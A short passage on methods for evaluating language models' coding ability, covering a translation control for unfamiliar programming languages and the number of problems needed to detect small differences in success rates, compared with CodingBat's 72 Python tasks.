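As a further control for an unfamiliar language, researchers can give the model a correct Python program and ask it to translate the program into that language. If it fails, its original score is little evidence of whether it can find a solution. If it succeeds, a failure on the original task is more likely to involve difficulty with the problem itself.

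Detecting small differences in success rates requires many problems. A researcher would need about 430 separate problems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 95% and 90%, but CodingBat has only 72 Python tasks.
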